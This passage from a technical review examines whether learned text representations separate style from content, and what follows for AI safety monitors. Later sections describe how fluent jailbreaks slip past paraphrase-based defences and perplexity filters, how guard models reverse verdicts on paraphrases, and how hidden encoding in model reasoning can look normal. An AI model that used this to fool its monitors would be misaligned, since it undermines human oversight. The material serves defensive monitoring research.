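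The theory held up less well on rendered images of objects such as teapots and hares. An object's class should count as content when only the colours change. When the researchers changed the hidden colour variables and rendered a new image, a classifier could identify the class from the representation perfectly. When they distorted the colours of the finished image, as people do in practice, the classifier's score dropped to 0.42. Cropping alone gave an even lower score, but combining small crops with colour distortion brought it back to 1.00. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the distortions introduced new features shared by both images in a pair, and that the encoder learned these instead of the class.

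### When a paraphraser makes the pairs

For text, the obvious way to make a pair is to paraphrase. Under the theorem, "content" then means whatever the paraphraser never alters, which is a precise but slightly odd definition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the same point about images, where the choice of distortion determines what is content and what is style.

Take the message "You'd be wise to hold the payroll report until Friday." Its topic is the payroll report, its request is to wait until Friday, and its tone suggests something bad will happen otherwise. Suppose the paraphraser turns it into "Please hold the payroll report until Friday." The encoder has to give both sentences the same output, so it discards the threat as style, and the theorem would count this as a complete separation. No monitor that sees only this representation could recover the threat, however much labelled data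 it had.

This paraphraser technically violates the third assumption, because its rewrites always have the same neutral tone instead of varying around the original. The threat still disappears, because if every tone must have the same output as the neutral one, all tones must have the same output as each other.

Suppose the writer often uses the phrase "at your earliest convenience", and the paraphraser copies it every time because it looks like a fixed expression. Both members of the pair then contain it, so it counts as content. The entropy term also rewards the encoder for keeping it, since the phrase helps to tell texts apart. If the phrase were common in the harmful training examples, a monitor could learn to use it as a shortcut for detecting harm.

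| What the paraphraser does | Tone | Stock phrase | Deadline in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralises tone and rewords the rest | Style | Style | Content |
| Neutralises tone but copies the stock phrase | Style | Content | Content |
| Keeps tone and rewords the rest | Content | Style | Content |
| Keeps tone but sometimes gets the deadline wrong | Content | Style | Style |

The last row shows how strict the definition is, since in theory even an occasional mistake about the deadline makes the deadline count as style.

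*CLAP* (2023) applies the theorem to a model trained on images and captions, and it defines content much more narrowly than in ordinary usage. Its prompts describe an object's class, size and colour, along with the type of image and its artistic style, but only the class is meant to be content. A small red car and a large blue car therefore have the same content. That is sensible for recognising cars, but a paraphrase of a witness statement would need to keep the size and colour.

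This also affects the argument that a monitor which responds only to content will catch bad intent. Whether content contains evidence of intent now depends on the paraphraser. A paraphraser that routinely softens threats removes some of that evidence before the monitor is trained.

### Where real paraphrasers break the assumptions

Real paraphrasers sometimes change the meaning, as the one in Pinneri and Louizos's test did. Cai and colleagues study the effect of such errors in pairs of images and captions, where a caption can leave out details or get them wrong, such as by calling a black cat red. They prove that the best encoder depends only on what the captions always mention and never get wrong. Their simulations added noise to the affected variables in 75% of pairs, so the results are weak evidence about a paraphraser that makes a mistake once in a hundred texts.

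Rare paraphrasing mistakes may matter less in practice than in theory. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) found that an encoder with enough capacity keeps anything the two members of a pair tend to share, even if they don't always share it. The representation would then probably keep a deadline that usually survives paraphrase, but unfortunately also a stylistic habit that usually does.

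Other stylistic habits may never change when a text is paraphrased. The paraphrases of Modarres and colleagues left layout and punctuation nearly intact, so an encoder trained on similar ones could learn to treat these features as content.

Style variables may also change together. Suppose a paraphraser always increases a text's length and formality by equal amounts, on some suitable scale. The difference between the two then stays constant, so the encoder can keep it. This violates the third assumption, which requires the changes to cover every nearby combination. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note the same problem with distorted images, and it seems at least as likely with a language model that always makes text formal in the same way.

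Language also consists of separate words, whereas the proof relies on smooth changes. Daunhawer and colleagues tested this with pairs of images and captions. The captions used five types of phrasing unrelated to the images, so the encoder should have discarded the phrasing type. But a classifier could still identify it from the representation 48% to 80% of the time, depending partly on the size of the representation. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the phrasing types being discrete. That can't be the full explanation, because Cai and colleagues also used discrete variables in one of their image tests, and the encoder mostly discarded what it should.

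Nobody knows how many content variables a text has, so a model may have too few outputs to capture all the content, or so many that it can also encode style. Cai and colleagues point out that the contrastive loss used in practice doesn't necessarily have the same minimum as the objective in the theorem.

The most serious problem for detecting intent is that $f$ isn't invertible for text. If the hidden content includes aims, a troll and a sincere commenter who post the same sentence have different hidden content, but no encoder can tell them apart.

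### Later theorems

Some later results relax the requirements on how the pairs are made. Daunhawer and colleagues allow the two members of a pair to come from different functions, such as a camera and a person writing captions, each with its own variables. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) covers more than two views, each of which may show only some of the hidden variables. This setting would suit several paraphrasers with different habits, since comparing their outputs could show which features each one preserves.

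An encoder can keep style as well as content. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023) uses knowledge of what each kind of change affects to recover individual style variables along with the content. If one set of rewrites changed only tone and another only layout, a developer could in principle keep tone and drop layout. This would require a paraphraser that can change one without the other, and the image experiments suggest this is hard.

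Other theorems don't require pairs. Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, deal with text directly. They assume that each style variable affects a smaller part of a text than each content variable does. Tense, for instance, mostly affects the verbs. They can then separate content from style even if the two depend on each other, as when reviewers praise food as "tasty" and films as "thrilling". To recover style as well, they assume that the part of a text affected by a content variable never lies entirely within the part affected by a style variable, or the reverse.

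The assumption is plausible for tense but doubtful for a monitor's purposes, since a menacing tone can affect every sentence, while the single word "not" can reverse the meaning. Yan and colleagues also count sentiment as style, so in a restaurant review, what someone ordered is content and whether they liked it is style. They still require $f$ to be smooth and invertible.

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses texts or images from several domains instead. The styles must differ enough between domains, but the hidden variables don't have to be statistically independent. *Beyond ICA* (2026) also drops the requirement that different hidden variables produce different observations. That removes a major obstacle to applying such theorems to language, but no such theorem makes it possible to distinguish two aims that lead to the same text.

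Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from assumptions that fit language better. Their hidden concepts are discrete, and several combinations of concepts can produce the same text. They mention a speaker's intent and tone as examples of things that may not be visible in a sentence. They then ask what a language model learns by predicting the next token, and conclude that its representation of a text $x$ is approximately

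$$\mathbf{f}(x)\approx\mathbf{A}\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+\mathbf{b}$$

where each $c_i$ is one possible combination of concepts, and $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are a fixed matrix and a fixed list of numbers. In other words, the model represents how probable each combination is, given the text. This would help to explain why simple probes work as well as they do.

This result doesn't separate content from style, because it treats both as concepts. The matrix may also lose information, since twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations and Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 numbers to represent them. The approximation is guaranteed to become accurate only as the text leaves less doubt about the concepts, whereas a well-hidden aim leaves a lot of doubt.

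Still, the result gives a reasonable idea of the most a monitor could find. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who ask a certain question about network scanning are administrators and 5 are intruders. At best, the representation of that question would contain those odds, whoever had asked it, and only more context could change them.

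## How well learned representations separate style from content

The theorems assume ideal pairs and perfectly trained encoders, so only experiments can show how well real models separate style from content. Most of these experiments come from authorship research, where the main obstacle is that style and subject are correlated in the training texts.

### How a network learns an author's style

LUAR, the network used earlier to judge imitations, turns a person's writing into an author representation. Training places texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart. LUAR uses learned features instead of the word counts of classical stylometry.

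The training data needs usernames but no description of anyone's style. In a simple version, each training example has three texts: an anchor $a$, another text $p$ by the same author, and a text $n$ by someone else. If $f$ is the network, training reduces

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+m\big)$$

where $m$ is a margin such as 0.1. If the squared distance is 0.50 to the same author's text and 0.45 to the other author's, the loss is 0.15, and training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart. The loss reaches zero once the other author's text is farther away by at least the margin. LUAR's own objective compares many texts at once but works on the same principle.

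Nothing in this formula refers to style. If one person posts mostly about sourdough and another about motorcycles, the network can bring the loss to zero by representing the topic. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021) tested whether networks trained on one of three sources (Amazon reviews, fan fiction or Reddit comments) also worked on the other two. Some transferred surprisingly well and others didn't, as one would expect if they had learned a mixture of style and topic.

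Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested how much of what authorship representations capture is style. They retrained LUAR on texts with every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb hidden, nearly half of all the words. On ordinary text, the retrained networks identified authors only slightly less well than before. For a network trained on fan fiction, hiding just the proper nouns improved results on all three kinds of text, probably because character names had been a misleading shortcut.

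The researchers then paraphrased the texts whose authors LUAR had to identify. For each text, the network ranks a pool of candidate texts by their similarity to it. It scores 1 if the right author's highest-ranked text comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/10 if it comes tenth. The table gives the average scores for LUAR and for SBERT, a network trained to represent meaning.

| Texts | LUAR, original → paraphrased | SBERT, original → paraphrased |
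|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 → 0.139 | 0.203 → 0.167 |
| Reddit comments | 0.263 → 0.026 | 0.043 → 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 → 0.025 | 0.165 → 0.069 |

When texts were paraphrased, LUAR lost about 90% of its score on Reddit and Amazon, while SBERT lost 40% and 58%. This is good evidence that LUAR depends heavily on wording. SBERT's losses are harder to interpret. Either the paraphrases lost some content or SBERT represents some style, and Wang and colleagues think the second is at least part of the explanation.

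They also repeated the Reddit test with versions of LUAR trained on more and fewer authors.

| Authors in training | Original | Paraphrased | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.188 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 90% |
| 1 million | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.237 | 90% |
| 5 million | 0.293 | 0.032 | 0.261 | 89% |

Paraphrasing lowers the larger networks' scores by more points, which Wang, in the survey of authorship identification cited earlier, takes as a sign that scale may reduce robustness. But the larger networks lose more points only because their scores start higher. The proportion lost hardly differs between networks, and the one with the most training data still scores highest after paraphrasing.

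### Three ways to control content

The most direct remedy is to make topic useless for telling authors apart. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, built 210,000 training examples from 100 Reddit communities. Each example had an anchor text, a second text by the same author, and a third by someone else. The first two texts stayed the same in every version of the data, but the third came from any of the communities, from the anchor's community, or from the anchor's conversation, depending on the version.

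A network trained with random texts by other authors had an AUC of 0.79 when the test also used random texts. When the other author's text came from the same conversation, the network's AUC fell to 0.58, barely better than the 0.53 of RoBERTa, the language model it started from. The network trained on same-conversation texts scored 0.71 on the random test and 0.69 on the same-conversation test, so someone who ran only the ordinary random test would have chosen the wrong network.

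Taking texts from the same conversation only roughly controls for content. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one text in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", their content alone suggests that they probably have different authors. The control may also overcorrect, because the other author's text always came from the anchor's conversation, while the same author's text did so only 27% of the time. A network could therefore do well by choosing the text whose topic was less like the anchor's. This network doesn't seem to have done that much, since it did slightly worse on the same-conversation test than on the random one, and the shortcut should have made it do better.

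*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, such as the active voice, contractions and emojis. The sentences in a pair say nearly the same thing, but only one has the feature. Each training example combines an anchor sentence that has the feature, a sentence on a different subject that also has it, and a third sentence that lacks it. In half of the examples, the third sentence is a paraphrase of the anchor, so the network has to place the anchor closer to a sentence with the same style but different content than to its own paraphrase. The final StyleDistance model was trained on an equal mix of these examples and Wegmann's.

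StyleDistance separates style from content according to a list of style features. People who checked its labelled sentences agreed with the labels 92% of the time. But another developer might reasonably reject the list, because it includes sarcasm, humour, positive sentiment and a tone of certainty, and a rewording that removed any of these would usually count as a bad paraphrase.

The third method, paraphrase inversion, needs neither author labels nor a list of features. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. They train an encoder as follows:

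1. A language model paraphrases a human text $t$, giving $P(t)$.
2. A style encoder, which training will adjust, turns the original text into a list of numbers $e_s$.
3. A second encoder, trained earlier to represent meaning and now frozen, turns the original into another list, $e_m$.
4. A small language model tries to rebuild the original from all three, and training reduces $-\log p(t\mid e_s,e_m,P(t))$.

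The paraphrase and the frozen encoder supply most of the meaning, so the style encoder can help only by adding what they miss, such as the writer's habit of leaving out capitals. The resulting representation had an average AUC of 0.74 on authorship verification. LUAR had 0.78, but it was trained on that task with a million authors.

However, the style encoder may also capture content. If the paraphrase drops a date and the frozen encoder represents dates poorly, the style encoder can reduce the loss by storing the date. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the meaning encoder will carry over into what their encoder treats as style. They found that changing the paraphraser had little effect, but they measured only how well the representation detected machine-written text, and a detector might work just as well if the representation also included a few dates.

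### When style and content compete

Wegmann and colleagues also devised the standard test of separation, STEL-or-Content. It compares an anchor sentence with two others, one that has the anchor's style but different content and one that paraphrases the anchor in a different style. If the anchor is "gonna be late, train's stuck again", the representation should place it nearer to "cant find my keys anywhere lol" than to "I shall be late, as the train has stopped again". Choosing at random would be right half the time.

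Before any training on authors, RoBERTa chose the matching style over the paraphrase 5% of the time. Training with random texts by other authors raised this to 24%, with texts from the same community to 32%, and with texts from the same conversation to 42%. Using texts from the same conversation therefore helped a lot, but even the best of these representations chose the paraphrase more often than the matching style.

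The averages hide large differences between features. Patel and colleagues give these scores:

| Representation | Formality | Complexity | Digits for letters | Contractions | Emojis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Wegmann, same conversation | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
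| StyleDistance, GPT-4 pairs only | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Wegmann's representation gets 0.22 here and 0.42 in the original paper mainly because the two papers average differently. The original test had 815 questions each on formality and complexity and 100 each on digits and contractions, and counted every question equally. Patel and colleagues added emojis and weighted all features equally. With the original weights and no emojis, the scores in the table would average about 0.43 for Wegmann's representation and 0.45 for StyleDistance, so the advantage of the synthetic pairs comes almost entirely from digits, contractions and emojis.

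Those are also the features StyleDistance had seen in training. When Patel and colleagues left all the tested features out of the GPT-4 pairs, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Formality and complexity held up well (0.67 and 0.28), but contractions fell from 0.22 to 0.00 and emojis from 0.07 to 0.01. Judging by these scores, the method mostly doesn't generalise to features unlike those in the training list, though Patel and colleagues conclude that it generalises reasonably well.

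A low score on this test doesn't prove that a representation mostly captures content. Wegmann's representation scored 0.02 on contractions, but it scored 0.96 on the original STEL test, where content can't affect the score, so it does represent contractions. It scored low on this test because a sentence with "it is" in place of "it's" keeps the rest of the wording, the punctuation and the length, and so resembles the anchor in nearly all of its style as well as its content. A representation can also score well merely by pushing apart any two texts that share content. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with STEL and authorship verification.

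They also looked at which texts their best representation grouped together. One group consisted almost entirely of posts with no final punctuation mark. Another contained posts by people who write "i" for "I", and a third contained posts with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. These features are independent of content, but the shape of an apostrophe often depends on the writer's phone or software, so some of what the representation captures may reflect the device rather than the writer's style.

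### A benchmark for style

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tests 40 models on a benchmark of 96 datasets, which makes it easier to see how much controlling for content reduces performance. The content-independence scores below come from tests like STEL-or-Content. Retrieval means finding other texts by the same author, scored as in the paraphrase experiment. The last two columns are AUCs for authorship verification, first on pairs where topic is a useful clue and then on pairs where it isn't.

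| Representation | Content independence | Author retrieval | Verification, topic helps | Verification, topic doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (best version for retrieval) | 0.106 | 0.776 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| STAR, trained like LUAR on other sources | 0.141 | 0.670 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Wegmann, same conversation | 0.323 | 0.459 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| StyleDistance | 0.442 | 0.496 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

No model does well on both content independence and author retrieval. LUAR is the best at finding authors but among the worst at ignoring content, while the content-controlled representations find authors only a little better than a list of function-word frequencies, which scored 0.431. This is partly because of how the benchmark is built. In ordinary collections, an author's favourite subjects are a legitimate clue to who wrote a text, so a model that ignores them loses useful evidence.

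When topic no longer helps, LUAR loses its lead and Wegmann's representation does best. But it beats LUAR by only about four points, and StyleDistance, which has the highest content independence in the table, beats LUAR by one. Content control seems to remove topic cues more effectively than it captures style.

StyleDistance's lead over Wegmann's representation on content independence is also overstated, because StyleDistance had trained on two of the eleven datasets behind that score. Without those two, the lead shrinks from about 12 points to about 2, according to Rivera Soto and colleagues.

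Under the benchmark's other way of combining datasets, the function-word list scored 0.145 on content independence, below LUAR's 0.198 and far below StyleDistance's 0.440. Function words carry very little content, so the list probably scored low because a paraphrase keeps many of the same function words, rather than because the list captured what the sentences were about. This supports the suspicion that these tests penalise shared wording as well as shared content.

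### Taking the content cue away by degrees

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, found a cleaner way to measure reliance on content. Translations of the Bible say the same things in different styles, so the researchers could decide exactly how strongly content predicted style. Their classifier had to name the translation that a passage came from. They controlled the overlap

$$\alpha=1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

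where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the translation before seeing the passage, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows which passage it is. With two equally common translations, $H(S)$ is one bit. If the translations have no passages in common, knowing the passage settles the answer, so $I(C;S)$ is also one bit and $\alpha=0$. If 40% of each translation's passages also appear in the other, $I(C;S)$ is 0.6 bits and $\alpha=0.4$. At $\alpha=1$ both translations contain the same passages, and content is no help at all.

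The table shows accuracy for two translations, where guessing gives 50%.

| Overlap in training | Tested at the same overlap | Tested where content is no help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier that could rely on content lost nearly 90% of its advantage over guessing when that cue was removed. The one trained with full overlap scored between 85.9% and 88.6% on every test. As with Wegmann's networks, the usual test on data like the training data would have favoured the worst classifier, here by eight points. At an overlap of 0.2, the classifier still relied mainly on content, and it didn't do as well as with full overlap until the overlap reached 0.8.

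Liu and colleagues then checked whether content remained in the classifier's internal representation. They trained a simple linear map, then compared representations to try to match a passage in one translation to the same passage in another. This succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained with no overlap and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. The content disappeared gradually during training.

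This result is the best evidence that a network will discard content when the examples make it clear that content is useless. But the test detects only content that a linear map can recover, so some may remain in another form. The measurements also come from a layer close to the final answer, where a classifier choosing between a few translations needs little information beyond what distinguishes them. The results cover only one model and one book.

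### Separate encoders for style and content

A developer can also build the separation into the network. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, use one encoder for style and another for content. They first train the style encoder on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, in much the same way as LUAR. A language model then learns to rebuild each document from its style and content representations. The same model also has to state whether two style representations belong to one author and whether two content representations share a subject, explaining each answer in words. The training pairs are deliberately hard, with one author writing on different subjects or different authors writing on similar ones.

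On a collection that covers five kinds of writing, from board-game reviews to science questions, the scores for finding authors were as follows (on the same scale as before, times 100):

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| LUAR | 29.2 |
| First training stage only | 41.2 |
| One encoder instead of two | 44.5 |
| Two encoders, with a simple classifier instead of explanations | 45.5 |
| Full system | 47.3 |

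The full system improves greatly on LUAR, but about two thirds of the improvement came from the first stage, which has no separate encoders. Using two encoders instead of one added 2.8 points. It had a larger effect on how often the right author appeared in the top eight, which rose from 58.3% to 72.2%. On two older collections, the system beat LUAR by 3.6 and 0.9 points.

Better retrieval isn't the same as better separation, though, and Man and colleagues don't report how much content remains in the style representation. They assume that the two representations $z_s$ and $z_c$ of a document $d$ are independent:

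$$q(z_s,z_c\mid d)=q(z_s\mid d)\,q(z_c\mid d)$$

This equation is a weaker constraint than it looks, because the system adds random noise to each representation and the equation requires only that the two sets of noise be unrelated. It would still hold if both encoders recorded the document's topic. Training does apply a small penalty for information in either representation, which discourages storing the same thing twice, and the hard pairs make topic a poor guide to authorship. But the loss does not directly penalise the style representation for containing topic information.

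The paper's own example suggests that some style representations also encode content. Two recipe reviews had the same author, and the system explained its verdict by citing their informal tone and phrases such as "make this again". It also mentioned that one review added spices to chicken and beans and the other added lemon juice. According to the paper, the system writes these explanations from the style representations alone. If so, the representations also encoded these ingredients. The system may have learned to encode such details because it trained on explanations written by another language model, and those explanations could also cite content.

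### Whether complete separation is possible

Wang and colleagues (the team that paraphrased LUAR's texts) write that completely separating style from content "may not be attainable", because some aspects of writing seem to belong to both. Sarcasm and certainty are good examples. The developer has to choose whether to treat them as style or content, as with the tone of a threat.

Correlation between style and content causes a different problem, which von Kügelgen and colleagues encountered in their simulations. If people write more formally about their jobs than about their hobbies, formality alone predicts the topic better than chance, so a developer who removed everything that predicts topic would also remove formality.

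Parallel texts solve this second problem because every style occurs with the same content. The Bible experiment, in which the researchers defined style in advance by translation, came close to complete separation. An author's habits are much harder to isolate, because thousands of people have never written out the same passages in their own words. The identifiability theorem, with style and content swapped, would also require pairs of texts with exactly the same style, and two texts by one person never match exactly in style.

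The pessimistic view therefore seems right for authors' habits but too strong for some single attributes. The best representations rank a match in formality above a match in content about 73% of the time, even on a test that favours shared wording. The best figure for contractions is 22%, though they are far easier to define.

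## What the separation offers people who build monitors

Developers who can partly separate style from content can make a monitor ignore style or treat it as separate evidence. Both approaches lead to some missed harm and false alarms.

### Rewriting a text before scoring it

If wording affects a monitor's scores, a language model could first rewrite each text in plain language. The monitor could then score the rewrite, with most of the slang, jargon and odd phrasing removed.

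The idea comes from defences that paraphrase a user's prompt before a chat model answers it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach against attacks in which an optimiser searches for a string of nonsense that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Such strings depend on their exact characters, which a paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce. Jain and colleagues found the defence promising, but paraphrasing could worsen the model's performance on ordinary prompts, so they suggested combining it with a detector that flags suspicious prompts.

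*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) makes several versions of each prompt by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it, or by changing smaller things such as verb tense. The model answers every version, and a majority vote decides the outcome.

Both defences fail unless the rewrite destroys whatever makes the attack work. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested semantic smoothing on 100 attacks written in fluent prose, where the harmful request is part of the meaning. They also tested a related method that hides 30% of the words and has the model fill the gaps. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

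| Model | No defence | Semantic smoothing | Hiding and refilling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 28.0 |
| Average of six models | 13.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 |

Even with no defence, the other four models refused every request, so the averages depend almost entirely on these two. The increase from 13.3% to 16.0% is small enough to be chance, but semantic smoothing clearly didn't help much. Pratap and colleagues explain that a faithful rewrite keeps the harmful intent along with the rest of the meaning. They also didn't tailor the attacks to the defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests on fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, because skilled attackers adapt.

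The same explanation is partly good news for monitors. If harmful intent survives rewriting, a chat model's defence fails, but a monitor can still flag the text. However, Pratap's experiment measured the models' answers, not a monitor's verdicts on rewritten prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B judged those answers, with human checks on a subset, and it is one of the guards that often reversed their verdicts on paraphrases.

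The evidence on monitors themselves is mixed. The probes that flagged harmless requests because of their sentence patterns mostly stopped flagging them after GPT-4o paraphrased them, so rewriting can remove false alarms. But guard models changed many confident "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" after a paraphrase, so rewriting could remove correct alarms too. A developer would have to measure both effects on the same monitor.

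The rewriting model may also refuse to paraphrase a text. When Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts, about 14% to 20% of the results were refusals. A monitor that scored only the refusal would be scoring harmless text, so the system should treat a refusal as a warning. Rewriting also adds a model call and delays the monitor's score. Researchers have also found that rewriting strong enough to remove hidden signals damages the content needed for the decision.

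### Scoring several paraphrases

A monitor could score several paraphrases of a text instead of one and act on the worst score. This should catch harmful texts that look harmless in only some wordings. But each extra paraphrase of a harmless text adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten scores are independent and each has a 1% false-positive rate, the formula used for the label flip rate gives a combined rate of $1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$, or 9.6%. A service that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would go from about 100 false alarms to about 960.

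Paraphrases of one text have much of their content in common, so their scores usually rise and fall together. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow bell curves and every pair of paraphrases has the same correlation. The false-positive rate for ten scores is then as follows:

| Correlation between scores | At least one false alarm in ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% |
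| 1 | 1.0% |

Leong notes that without the bell-curve assumption, the combined rate must lie between the highest individual rate (here 1%) and the sum of the rates (here 10%).

Correlation between the paraphrases' scores also limits the benefit of scoring several of them. If ten paraphrases of a harmful text always get nearly the same score, the most suspicious score is hardly more informative than the first. Scoring several paraphrases helps only when the monitor is sensitive to wording, which is also when the extra scores add the most false alarms.

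To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, the operator can raise the threshold until each score has a rate of about 0.1%. This works however correlated the scores are, but it is stricter than necessary when they are highly correlated. The stricter threshold will miss some harmful texts that a single score would have caught, so a fair test would compare a single score and the combined scores at the same overall false-positive rate.

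Leong ran a similar test with several classifiers instead of several paraphrases, using 49 harmful texts that one classifier had wrongly passed. The best additional classifier flagged 46 of them, and the best pair flagged 48, as did all three together. Leong kept each classifier's threshold unchanged, so the pair may have raised too many extra false alarms to justify its two extra detections. Training a guard model to score paraphrases alike, as Pinneri and Louizos did, avoids repeated scoring but can make a wrong verdict more consistent.

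### Changes of style as an alarm

Style can also serve as separate evidence. A monitor could learn the usual style of an account's text and raise an alarm when that style suddenly changes. Models keep recognisable habits even after their text is paraphrased, so a change could mean that a different person or model has started writing.

It could also have many innocent causes. In the repeated disguise experiment, writing about a new subject on a new occasion probably hid more authors than deliberate disguise did. People also start using a model to polish their messages, and companies replace one model with another.

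Suppose a company monitors 10,000 accounts and intruders have taken over 10 of them. Its detector catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags 2% of the other 9,990 accounts, or about 200, because their owners have changed how they write. Only 9 of the roughly 209 flagged accounts have been taken over, so about 96% of the alarms are false.

The alarm is more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose half of the intruders ask for a payment to a new recipient, compared with 1% of ordinary users. If such requests are unrelated to changes of style, requiring both signs leaves about 4.5 real alarms and 2 false ones. In practice the two may be related, since someone who starts a new job may write differently and pay new people.

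A simpler alarm flags text with high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. The attacks that Jain and colleagues studied contain nonsense strings with very high perplexity. Their filter caught nearly all of these attacks, but also flagged about 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average. Pratap and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on their fluent attacks at five thresholds, and it flagged none of the attacks.

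Odd wording is just as ambiguous when a model produces it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduce a passage of strangely worded reasoning by OpenAI's o3 and say it could be harmless or an attempt to encode something. They point out that strange text can be a by-product of training, and that hidden content can look entirely normal.

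### Noticing that incoming text has changed

A monitor may become less reliable when people start writing in ways that its training data didn't cover. Operators rarely have correct labels for new texts, so they can't just track the monitor's accuracy. Leong tracks the distribution of the monitor's scores instead.

1. The system stores the scores of an initial set of texts, for example 100.
2. It keeps a moving window of the 100 most recent scores.
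3. For every possible score $x$, it compares the share of scores up to $x$ in the two sets, $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $\hat F_{w}(x)$, and takes the largest difference:

$$D=\max_x\left|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

4. It raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold set on text with no known change.

If 90% of the original scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.3.

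Leong tested this with four classifiers, which each scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of a different kind. The table shows the average number of new texts that arrived before the alarm. The code-switched texts, which mix languages, were in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Code-switched texts | False alarms without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
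| DeBERTa (86 million parameters) | 28 | 32 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation (86 million) | 35 | 33 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 70 | 94 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 86 | 83 | 8.0% |

Every stream eventually triggered an alarm. Across these and three other kinds of change, 86.8% of runs had an alarm only after the change and none in a matched stream that didn't change.

However, the new texts were mostly harmful and the original ones harmless, so the alarms may reflect the change in content more than in wording. A better test of wording would compare harmful prompts with their own paraphrases, and harmless prompts with theirs. Refusals made up about 14% to 20% of the paraphrases and 20% to 30% of the code-switched texts. Removing the paraphrases that Leong could identify as refusals barely changed the delay for DeBERTa and shortened it from 67 to 61 texts for Llama Guard.

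Leong suggests that Llama Guard may have been slow on the code-switched texts because its scores don't depend much on such surface changes. But a guard that could detect harm in these texts should have given the harmful ones high scores and raised an alarm quickly, so the delay could equally mean that Llama Guard scored many harmful texts as harmless.

The alarm also goes off for harmless changes. On a mixture of ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%, so operators need to calibrate the alarm on their own traffic and recalibrate it when that traffic changes.

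Shift detection works on groups of texts, so it would not detect one user rewording one request. In a simulation, new texts had to make up at least 20% of the stream for one method to detect them 80% of the time. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but only after about 930 texts. How often it raises false alarms on mixed traffic is unclear, because two runs of the same experiment gave almost opposite results.

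An alarm doesn't fix the monitor. Leong tried an automatic correction that lets the classifier return more than one label when it is uncertain. With this correction, DeBERTa's answers included the right label for 78.5% of paraphrases, up from 39.5%, but the other three classifiers gained at most 1.5 percentage points. Someone would usually have to read a sample of the new texts and decide whether the monitor needs retraining.

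### Harmless text flagged for its style

Creative writing caused most of the false alarms on mixed traffic. Before that experiment, Leong had removed 62% of the creative prompts because DeBERTa scored them as unsafe. A monitor that flags harmless text for its style can be particularly unfair to speakers of a dialect, because their everyday writing triggers it.

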